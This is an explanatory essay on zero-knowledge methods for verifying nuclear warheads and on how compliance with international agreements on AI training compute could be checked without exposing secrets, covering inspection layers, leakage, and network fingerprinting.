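An ordinary proof often reveals why a claim is true. For instance, the simplest way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain that a zero-knowledge proof avoids this through interaction and chance, since the person checking the claim asks questions that the other side cannot predict.

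Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, give a mathematical example. Alice claims to know the two prime factors of a very large number *N*. Knowing them makes it easy to find square roots "modulo *N*" (using only remainders after division by *N*), which is otherwise very hard. Bob picks a number *W* and sends Alice *X* = *W*² (mod *N*). She picks a random number *R* and sends back *R*² and *XR*² (mod *N*). Bob then asks for the square root of one of them. A liar could prepare an answer to either question but not to both, so each round has an even chance of exposing her. The random *R* keeps Bob from learning Alice's square root of *X*, which could help him work out the factors.

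### A negative of the warhead

The physical version begins by sending a beam of fast neutrons through the object to a bank of detectors. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. For a warhead, that picture would be secret.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed that the host preload each detector with the counts that the warhead's image would lack. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 counts, about what each detector would record with nothing in the way. If a detector behind a dense part of the reference warhead would record 400, the host exposes it to neutrons in private until it holds 600, and a detector that would record 700 gets 300. If the inspected warhead is identical to the reference, the inspector then sees about 1,000 counts on every detector.

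The 2012 version instead loaded pairs of detectors with identical random numbers, so that only the difference between the two would be meaningful. But it needed a special counter that existed only as a design, whereas the later version can use bubble detectors. These are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid above its boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The bubbles from the later exposure therefore add to those the host preloaded, and nobody can tell them apart.

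A tube of gel has no circuits in which to hide a transmitter. It also contains no secret information after a successful test, so the inspector can check that it works. With an electronic barrier, the host would generally not let her examine the equipment again after it had measured a warhead.

### Why the noise matters

Neutrons arrive at random, so two identical exposures rarely give the same count. If the average count is *N*, the typical random spread is about √*N*. As a share of the count, it is

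√*N* / *N* = 1 / √*N*

At 1,000 counts the spread is about 32, or 3.2%, so a change in the warhead that altered one detector's count by 2% would be too small to distinguish from random variation. At 10,000 counts the spread is 100, or 1%. To detect a change half as large, the inspector needs four times as many counts.

In the INMM paper's simulations with 367 detectors, 1,000 counts could be enough to detect that a large amount of material had been removed or replaced, for example tungsten with lead. But if the host replaced only 7% of a test object's roughly 8 kilograms of tungsten with lead, inspectors might need 32,000 counts per detector for a 95% chance of detecting it. Adding detectors at the side to pick up neutrons from fission should make some substitutions easier to detect. Even with a genuine item, about 17 of the 367 detectors would differ from the expected count by more than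 two standard deviations, so the two sides must agree in advance on a statistical test for the whole set.

The noise could also leak the secret. Suppose the host loaded exactly 600 counts into a detector each time. The total would still average 1,000, but all of its spread would come from the 400 neutrons that passed through the warhead. Over many tests, the inspector would see a spread of about 20 instead of 32, and because 20² is 400, she could work out the number that the preload was meant to hide. The host therefore needs a preload with natural random variation. The preload and the exposure then have a combined spread of √(600 + 400), or about 32, the same as 1,000 neutrons would produce with no warhead there.

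### Random pairing

A host with a dummy warhead could preload the detectors to complement the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to present several items, including the reference, and one set of preloaded detectors per item. The inspector decides which set goes with which item. With one reference and one dummy, she has an even chance of choosing a pairing that exposes the dummy.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for larger groups. Suppose a host presents *n* items, of which one is the genuine reference and the rest are dummies. It brings one set of detectors to match the reference and *n* − 1 sets to match the dummies. The inspector happens to give the genuine set to the reference with probability 1/*n*. If she doesn't, there will be a mismatch, which the test misses with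 a probability of at most *β*. The host's chance of escaping is therefore no more than

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten items and *β* = 0.1, that is 19%. A second independent round would cut it to under 4%. The inspector also chooses the item's angle and the neutron energy, so the host must prepare sets for every combination she might ask for.

### The Princeton experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at PPPL with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood. A generator sent neutrons through the cubes to a row of seven bubble detectors. The team repeated each test ten times and added up the bubbles, for an expected total of 1,191 per detector.

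The experimenters tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. The identical arrangement passed, and chance alone would produce deviations at least as large as those measured about 47% of the time. The test easily detected a mirror image of the pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a mismatch at least that large about 1.3% of the time, so the verdict would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed on.

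When the inspected item was identical to the reference, the counts had a spread of about 51 around the expected total, close to the predicted 54 but well above the ideal of about 35. Part of the excess came from calibrating the detectors, and part from noise in the team's picture of the reference. That noise depends on what is inside the reference, so it could leak information over many inspections. A host could reduce the noise by taking more pictures beforehand.

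The result is good evidence that the arithmetic of preloading works with real neutrons, but the experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. A student poster from PPPL describes a planned follow-up that would try to distinguish nuclear materials of the same shape but different isotopic composition.

### Two objects at once

Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, thought the preloads gave the host too much control. The host makes them in private, keeps the inspector away from the detectors and conducts the measurement. *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (R&D World, 2017), an article written by Sandia, describes his alternative, CONFIDANTE.

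CONFIDANTE has a single neutron detector inside a rotating cylinder. The cylinder has a pattern of openings and solid blocks, and one half of the pattern is the inverse of the other. The two objects being compared stand on opposite sides of it. As the cylinder turns, the detector receives neutrons from one object through some of the openings and from the other through the complementary ones. The total rate stays constant if the objects are identical and rises and falls if they differ.

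Because the detector never holds a secret image, the inspector can in principle run the measurement herself. Sandia tested the method at Lawrence Livermore on two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide, and the detector's count rate stayed constant. As expected, two different objects did not cancel out.

The constant rate may still hint at how much plutonium the objects contain, since it presumably depends on how many neutrons they give off. Marleau also warned that a slight misalignment could reveal the objects' outlines. He suggested reducing the data to a single number showing whether the rate is consistent with random noise. That would protect the host, but if a computer calculates the number, both sides need to trust the computer.

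### The encrypting foil

In 2016 a group at MIT led by R. Scott Kemp proposed using a metal foil to keep a warhead's composition secret during inspection. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes the method. A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own particular energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts known only to the host. The foil's atoms absorb and re-emit some of the remaining X-rays at those energies, and a detector counts the re-emitted X-rays. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at that isotope's energies.

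Suppose the detector records 30 counts for one isotope. The warhead may have blocked half the X-rays at that energy, if the foil would otherwise give 60 counts, or 70% of them, if it would give 100. The inspector cannot tell which, but she can measure the reference and another item with the same foil and see whether the readings agree. She repeats the comparison at several angles because a dummy might match from only one side. The detector returns only one number for each isotope, so it cannot form an image.

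Vavrek (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, reports that MIT experiments could distinguish a stand-in for a genuine warhead from a stand-in for a hoax with high confidence in realistic measurement times. The evidence so far is more modest than Kemp's description of the method as "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

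An inspector could also combine many single-number readings into a picture of the object. In a 2026 study, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and colleagues reconstructed a ball and two layered spheres from 1,030 simulated readings each, with 1% noise. They assumed the centre's position was known and left the foil out of the calculation, so the result does not defeat the whole method. But it shows that a treaty should limit how many readings an inspector may take, much as it should fix the thresholds of an electronic barrier.

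The MIT researchers have since turned to slow neutrons, which each isotope also absorbs at particular energies. Simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* suggested that a measurement could take less than a second with a suitable pulsed source. A later experiment, reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, found that inspectors could infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and its encrypting filter. If the two together appear to contain 6 kilograms of plutonium, for example, the inspector knows only that the warhead has no more than 6. The experimenters calculated that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this limit too loose to be useful.

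The neutron detector still recorded a detailed spectrum that might have contained other secrets. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that removed most of that spectrum, using about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no computer. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so each isotope reduces the count at particular times. The circuit counted only neutrons that arrived in two short windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not, and displayed the totals on a row of lamps.

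The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for a thin plate of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for the hoax. The difference was about six times the measurement error. Only 15 of the circuit's parts handled the raw signal, so inspectors could X-ray them or take copies apart, which is much easier than checking a modern chip. But inspectors would also have to check the detector, the cables and the neutron generator. The generator's output varied by more than 15% within one day, and the researchers based their main result on two days without that problem. They have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on a dummy with the right material in the wrong shape.

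### The reference has to be genuine

All these methods show that an item matches the reference, but not that the reference is a warhead. In September 2014 Sandia brought together specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control to examine the Princeton proposal. They pointed out that the items a host declared could all be identical and still be equivalent to an empty container. They saw no way to avoid needing a reference that the inspector already trusts.

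As with stored templates, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick the reference warhead from the host's deployed missiles. She would then have to be sure that the warhead removed from the missile is the same one later placed in front of the detectors.

In the Princeton method, the reference warhead has to be present at every inspection so that it can receive any of the preloaded sets. Without it, the host could bring only dummies, with preloads that match them, and every item would pass. Both sides would therefore have to guard the reference between inspections, possibly for years, inside the host's facilities. A stored template also needs protection, but the two sides could lock it in a safe. The host would presumably also have to set aside one warhead of each type.

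Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the method "pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere". This is fair, but trading one problem for the other may still be worthwhile, because guarding a few objects with seals and cameras, though difficult, is more familiar to inspectors than finding a hidden function in a chip.

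The comparison also needs a tolerance, because two genuine warheads of the same type may differ slightly in manufacture. If the test is too sensitive, it will reject genuine warheads and show the inspector how they differ. If it is too lenient, a host could remove some plutonium from a warhead and still pass.

### When the test fails

The detectors show a flat field if the item is genuine and a partial image if it doesn't match. The INMM paper describes this as an extra reason not to cheat, since a host that presents a dummy risks exposing its own secrets. But an honest host could also expose them by accident, for example by putting the wrong set of detectors behind an item. At worst, if the neutron source failed to come on, the detectors would show the whole preload, which is a negative of the warhead. With a separate neutron counter, like the one in the Princeton experiment, the host could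 detect that failure before anyone looked at the tubes.

Small errors in alignment are harder to notice. Suppose a detector sits at the edge of a dense part, where the expected count jumps from 400 to 700. If the item is off by a twentieth of the detector's width, that detector could gain about 15 counts. In one test, this gain would be too small to distinguish from the spread of 32. But if the same error recurred in 100 tests, the spread of the average would fall to about 3, and the edge would be detectable. An inspector who kept her records could build an outline of the warhead, even though every test had passed.

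Sandia's specialists also expected inspectors to want to see the equipment reject a false item, since an instrument that passes every item is useless. That demonstration would reveal some of the secret preload. They suggested mixing the detectors together before anyone reads them, so that the inspector knows the counts but not where each detector stood. This would destroy the picture, though they were unsure whether the variation in the counts might still reveal something secret. Letting the host check the results first would also protect the secret, but the host could then withhold a failed result, which would make the inspector's random choice a weaker safeguard.

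Repetition also takes longer than in cryptography. Computers can finish the square-root exchange in seconds, but a neutron measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. More measurements would increase confidence but also leak more information, so the two sides would have to decide how much leakage to accept.

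### Tests without warheads

The experiments have used metal cubes, uranium plates and plutonium dioxide, none of which has the complicated structure of a weapon. Kowitt and colleagues expect more realistic objects to produce more complex signals, and small differences in how two items are positioned might make the test reject a genuine item. Much of what outsiders know about warhead design comes from theoretical models published after the Black Sea Experiment of 1989, when the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma rays from a real warhead. The spheres that Fichtlscherer and colleagues reconstructed were based on those models.

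Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that adds deep learning to this kind of zero-knowledge test. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* also proposes using neural networks, and considers dummies with the wrong material and dummies with the wrong structure.

In 2017 Marleau hoped to try CONFIDANTE at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. He argued that such tools had to be ready before treaty talks began, because there would be little time for research after that.

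## What would inspectors of AI learn beyond compliance?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation before starting it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) bases its argument about AI verification on a case like this. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large data centres would keep records that were hard to alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare selected records with lists of chips, and could ask for managed access to a site if something looked wrong.

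The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping anything. Daley thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would prefer to hide its work from its rival.

### What inspectors would need to see

The size of a training run is roughly

*operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

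where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and that a data centre runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% utilisation the chips perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. At 40% they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the operator should have declared the run. An inspector who has only counted the chips cannot tell which happened.

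Knowing the utilisation would not be enough to establish compliance either. Over the 90 days, the chips might have been used for hundreds of small experiments, for answering customers' questions, or for one part of a larger run spread over several sites. The inspector therefore needs more evidence, and each kind could reveal something unrelated to compliance.

| What the inspector needs | Why | What else it could reveal |
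|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | Sets an upper limit on the computation | Possible targets, and the country's total capacity |
| Network layout | Large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly | How a developer builds its clusters, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Utilisation and outage logs | Turns a chip count into operations | The developer's efficiency, and how fast the state could mobilise its compute |
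| Workload records | Show what the chips were doing | Weights, training methods, training data and users' conversations |
| Model tests | Check that the model fits its declaration | What the model can do, and where its safeguards fail |
| Site visits | Check that the hardware fits the declaration | Military or intelligence work in the same building |

The workload records are the most sensitive item. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, proposes that hosts declare their model weights, training code, and training and usage data. Protective technology would check these files and release only a result, so inspectors would not read them.

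An agreement about training could still expose users' data to inspectors. A host could hide a training run by claiming that its chips were serving customers, and to test that claim the inspectors would need evidence of what customers asked and what the model answered.

Inspectors could also learn from records that look harmless individually. Daley points out that a series of brief compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and published papers to estimate when the next model is due. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so the host has to guess what future systems could work out from them.

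Harack, Trager and colleagues are less worried about the visits themselves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, they argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would see the layout, equipment and cables she came to check, but would be very unlikely to notice a serious secret using only her own senses. This seems right about a single visit, but it doesn't address Daley's main concern, which is what a government can work out from months of records.

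Military work in the same building is harder to protect, because even its presence may be secret. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, before any inspections begin. They also suggest research on data centres built in containers, for armed forces that do not want a rival to know where their chips are. Inspectors could check a container and fit it with monitors, and the host could then move it to an undisclosed place.

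### Why copied weights are worse than a glimpsed warhead

A spy who learns how a warhead works saves her country some research, but the country still needs plutonium, factories and people who can build the weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Harack and colleagues estimate that training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas someone who already has a model's weights can make small changes and run it on a modest scale for thousands. The owner keeps the original, so they may not notice the theft, and it is hard to prove afterwards that no other copies exist.

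Among the older cases, the closest parallel to a model's weights is the drug company's microbe, which a competitor could regrow from a few cells. Someone who obtained a single copy of the weights could likewise make as many more as they wanted.

The size of a model's weights helps protect them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. An inspector who gets only yes-or-no answers learns at most one bit from each, so she could never extract the model that way. The danger comes from equipment that can copy files in bulk.

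Training methods contain much less information than weights. A valuable method may consist of a few settings, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. An engineer could also remember the method. A narrow channel therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the methods, although rivals may learn some methods anyway when staff change jobs.

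Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, because a competitor can do little with a list of data centres. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Between a missile silo and a fermenter

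AI, like biotechnology, does badly on both distinguishability and integration, so it is harder to inspect than a missile silo. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a further difficulty. An inspector of AI may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas an inspector looking for sarin has to establish whether it is there.

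Daley nevertheless places AI somewhere between missiles and biology. A large training cluster draws a lot of power, needs cooling and fast networks, and depends on chips from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors may be able to find it much as they would find a silo. Once inside, however, they would see equipment that, like a fermenter, looks the same whatever it is making.

Chips are also easier to track than germs because they do not multiply. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a known stock of computing power inspectors can account for, the less is left for cheating. This resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant, with chip-hours in place of tonnes. A finished model is more like a germ because anyone who has it can copy it, which is a good reason to monitor training, before the model is finished.

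The comparison with silos weakens if developers can train one model efficiently across many sites, because inspectors then have to look at smaller data centres too, and will see more that is irrelevant. It also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a run that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. To catch the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level, and many more sites would come under inspection.

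In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no accepted equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. The reference case avoids this difficulty by counting operations. Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Many of the secrets at stake would therefore belong to companies that had not signed the treaty, as they did when Russian inspectors visited Pfizer.

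### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions: whether the host did what it declared, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known data centres are being used for anything undeclared, and whether the host has chips that inspectors don't know about. In the reference case the last two matter most, because the obvious way to cheat is not to declare a run.

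A cheating host will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing an undeclared run in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the host will build a secret one, and the inspectors' chance of catching the host will be 30%.

The working paper describes six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

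1. Security features inside the AI chips could make them keep signed records of their work.
2. Network taps could sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors outside the chips could measure such things as power use, while trusted computers re-ran samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes could give employees a safe way to report violations.
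5. Inspectors could interview employees about a narrow, agreed list of subjects.
6. National intelligence agencies could look for violations on their own.

The first layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but it relies on the host's own chips to report on the host. The second and third layers use separate devices, which engineers could fit to existing chips. These devices could contain hidden spying functions, as the American antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations reportedly did. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple designs, take random samples apart and physically limit what each device can transmit.

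The other three layers rely on the fact that a secret is hard to keep when many people know it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The interviews could also reveal trade secrets, so they would keep to agreed subjects. The sixth layer is espionage, so the host cannot negotiate what spies collect.

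Using several layers helps the inspectors but may put the host's secrets at greater risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each layer independently has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of leaking an important secret. With three layers, the chance of detection rises to about 88% and the chance of a leak to about 14%. A host might therefore resist a third layer that the inspectors consider a sensible precaution.

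### How ready are the methods?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They are optimistic about placing devices outside the chips, and think engineers might build and install these after as little as several months of focused work. Their plan also needs a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides together, that would run tests on secret data without either side seeing it.

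In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that such a facility would be easy to create. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and think the security features in existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Yet they believe governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors could make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

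Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they think the layers that depend on people would be the quickest to set up. Harack and colleagues put less weight on people, arguing that in a high-stakes agreement the host could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation, or give secret work only to loyal staff.

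These estimates are closer than they look, because all three groups think the methods that would best protect secrets are unfinished. They differ more on what governments should do if they need an agreement before those methods are ready. MIRI's answer would expose more of the host's secrets and assumes that governments fear AI enough to accept that. Neither state in the reference case has to fear AI that much, since each wants only a warning.

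### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that under these conditions, solving one problem can make another worse. A host that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves the other side unsure whether the host is complying. Politicians, military leaders and officials whose support the agreement needs can cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Inspectors can meet that standard only by seeing more, which increases the host's fear of espionage.

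Better monitoring technology does not necessarily make verification easier, because an AI system that is good at spotting a prohibited training run is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same data. A host that expects its rival's analysts to improve may therefore offer less data.

Demands for more proof can be dishonest, though they aren't always. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification: cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, and opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater could easily use it. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Scientific evidence could narrow the disagreement but could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Negotiators on AI would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors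 must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon, and an opponent could always describe another way to cheat.

Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The parties would need to separate the fact they want to check from everything else in the data, and the host would need a way to confirm what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Before a system was used, technical experts would test what it leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined its answers with other information. An information barrier could meet part of the requirement by hiding a reading, but filterability also covers what happens to the answers afterwards.

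Daley does not claim that anyone can do this yet. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says these results do not show that a whole system would hold up against a hostile state. An agreed filter also cannot restrict what a rival's intelligence services learn elsewhere.

Some of the exposure also comes from the agreement itself. The rival learns from each advance declaration that a large run is about to start, and after a few years of declarations it would know how often the host trains a new model. No filter could remove this information, because it is the warning the two sides agreed to exchange.

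### Is the loop inevitable?

The loop could settle down. Suppose each demand for access makes the host more cautious, and this caution leads to another demand *g* times as large as the last. If *g* is below 1, all the demands together add up to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

times the first one. With *g* at 0.5 the total is twice the original demand, which a host might accept. With *g* at 0.9 it is ten times, and if *g* reaches 1 there is no limit. Filterability would help by lowering *g*, since each new request would expose less. Daley himself expects his measures to slow the loop and not to break it.

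The older cases give Daley's account mixed support. In the test-ban talks, better seismology led Western governments to ask for fewer inspections, but Khrushchev still refused them. At Votkinsk, the two sides settled the X-ray dispute within about a month, probably because the Soviet objections concerned one machine that engineers could change. The biological weapons protocol fits Daley's account better, because the American government believed that no amount of access would settle its doubts.

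The loop therefore seems most dangerous where more access brings little more certainty. In AI, this is more true of searching for secret chips than of checking a known data centre, where inspectors can at least add up the chip-hours.

Daley also proposes that both sides test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI negotiators could not wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of testing that they can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. He also wants checks during training, because discovering a training run after the model is finished and copied gives no warning.

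### Who would inspect?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. The institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

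The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is preliminary. It shows whom governments chose as inspectors, but not which inspectors leaked less or caught more cheating.

Judging by that record, the United States and China would probably inspect each other, each sending its own people into the other's most valuable laboratories. Baker and colleagues think a host may more easily trust a third party not to steal, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that large states collect. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The Iraqi experience suggests that inspectors who need a government's intelligence may end up working on its terms.

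For an agreement with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of indicators such as power use and chip exports, with site visits as a second layer. Unusual compute activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. This could avoid the reluctance that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused, though a false alarm would open an innocent company's site to inspectors.

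Staffing would be difficult too. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An organisation paying the lower salary would keep losing inspectors to the companies they had inspected or to those companies' competitors, and the inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

Chinese and Western academics, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Venice in 2024 and, according to Harack and colleagues, stressed the need for AI verification. The participants could not commit any government to accepting inspectors, and Daley's case still depends on Washington and Beijing both wanting a deal.

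## Can the use of AI compute be confirmed without seeing the work?

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre still needs evidence that they ran the jobs the host declared and no other large ones. The host could prove this by letting her read everything that ran, but that would reveal the secrets it wants to protect.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world, rather than the chips, because a hidden job is of little use if its results cannot leave the building. The inspector would keep a fingerprint of everything that passed through the cables. Later she would pick fingerprints at random, and the host would have to account for them by rerunning the work to see whether it gives the same result.

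### A tap on every cable

Cankaya and colleagues' design is for a data centre that uses a trained model to answer customers' questions. Equipment at the entrance decrypts each question and sends it to the chips as plain text, and the answer returns by the same route. All traffic to and from the chips would pass through a gateway device just inside the entrance.

The device first cleans the traffic of possible hidden messages. Data travels in small packets, each with a header that works like an address label. Some parts of a header can hold almost any number and could hide a message, so the device overwrites them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.

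The new numbers have to be unpredictable, or outsiders might hijack customers' connections. Neither side should be able to choose them, so the host and the inspector each have a machine that picks a number and commits to it before receiving the other's. The device combines the two numbers, writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the host's number is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was.

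Next, a processor that the inspector trusts turns each group of packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the packets change and does not reveal their contents. It sends the inspector only the hashes, over a separate optical fibre. A passive glass splitter on that fibre gives the host an identical copy of the signal. The host can then calculate every hash from its own record of the packets and confirm that nothing else was sent.

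The host keeps the complete records and the inspector keeps their hashes. If the host later alters a record, its hash will no longer match the one the inspector holds.

Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and challenges the host to account for them. The host sends the questions and answers behind each one to a sealed facility, along with the model's weights. Computers there run the questions through the declared model again, rebuild the packets and recalculate the hash. The inspector learns only whether it matches the original. The facility could be on the host's own site, so that the weights never leave the site.

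The two sides also have to agree how many packets each hash covers. One hash per packet would give the inspector an enormous number to store, while one hash for a whole month would mean replaying a month of work for a single challenge. Very small groups also weaken the secrecy. AI models write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. If each hash covered only one token, the inspector could calculate the hash of every possible token and look up which one the model had written. With 100 packets to a hash, there are far too many combinations to try.

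Storing the records would be affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

### Who has to trust which part

An electronic information barrier for warheads is a device that both sides have to trust, whereas in this design each side trusts its own electronics and watches the other's through glass.

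| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number machines | Each side relies on its own | One honest machine makes the result random |
| Device that cleans the packets | Neither | Both sides watch its output through splitters |
| Processor that calculates the hashes | The inspector | The host gets a copy of everything it sends |
| Device that re-times the hashes | The host | The inspector's processor checks that the hashes are unchanged |
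| Optical splitters | Both | They contain no electronics |
| Sealed replay facility | Both | The design leaves this open |

The re-timing device is there to keep the inspector's processor from leaking secrets through the timing of its hashes. The host controls the device and can therefore be sure that the timing is harmless.

Dividing the equipment this way avoids having to check that a modern chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture would be enough against a capable state. With the splitters, the host can check everything that comes out of the inspector's processor, so it does not have to know what the processor is doing inside.

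This argument is good as long as the fibre is the only way for data to leave. The inspector's processor reads every customer's conversation in plain text, so a transmitter hidden in it, like the antennas reported in UNSCOM's relay stations, could leak them. The inspector, in turn, worries that the host has another cable or a radio link that bypasses the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is monitoring the building for this and leave the methods to others.

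If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the inspector can presumably still count the hashes and see how busy the data centre is from week to week. Daley worried about months of harmless-looking records like these.

The claim that no processor needs both sides' trust also applies only to the gateway, not to the sealed facility, which has to hold the weights and report its result accurately. Cankaya and colleagues treat the facility as a separate problem. They suggest that it could use the same type of chip as the host, with taps controlling what leaves the room, or software that imitates the host's chips exactly. Until someone builds such a facility, the hardest part of the warhead problem remains, although it now concerns one small room instead of a whole data centre.

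### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the host's records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The inspector's chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false and an inspector checks 3,200, the chance that she finds no false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so she has about a 96% chance of catching the host.

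The formula does not include the total number of records. If one in a thousand records is false, 3,200 random checks work equally well whether a data centre has a million records or a trillion. The total matters a little when it is small. In the warhead store with 1,000 containers, inspectors needed about 260 measurements for a 95% chance of noticing that 1% were fakes. With an unlimited number of containers, they would need 299.

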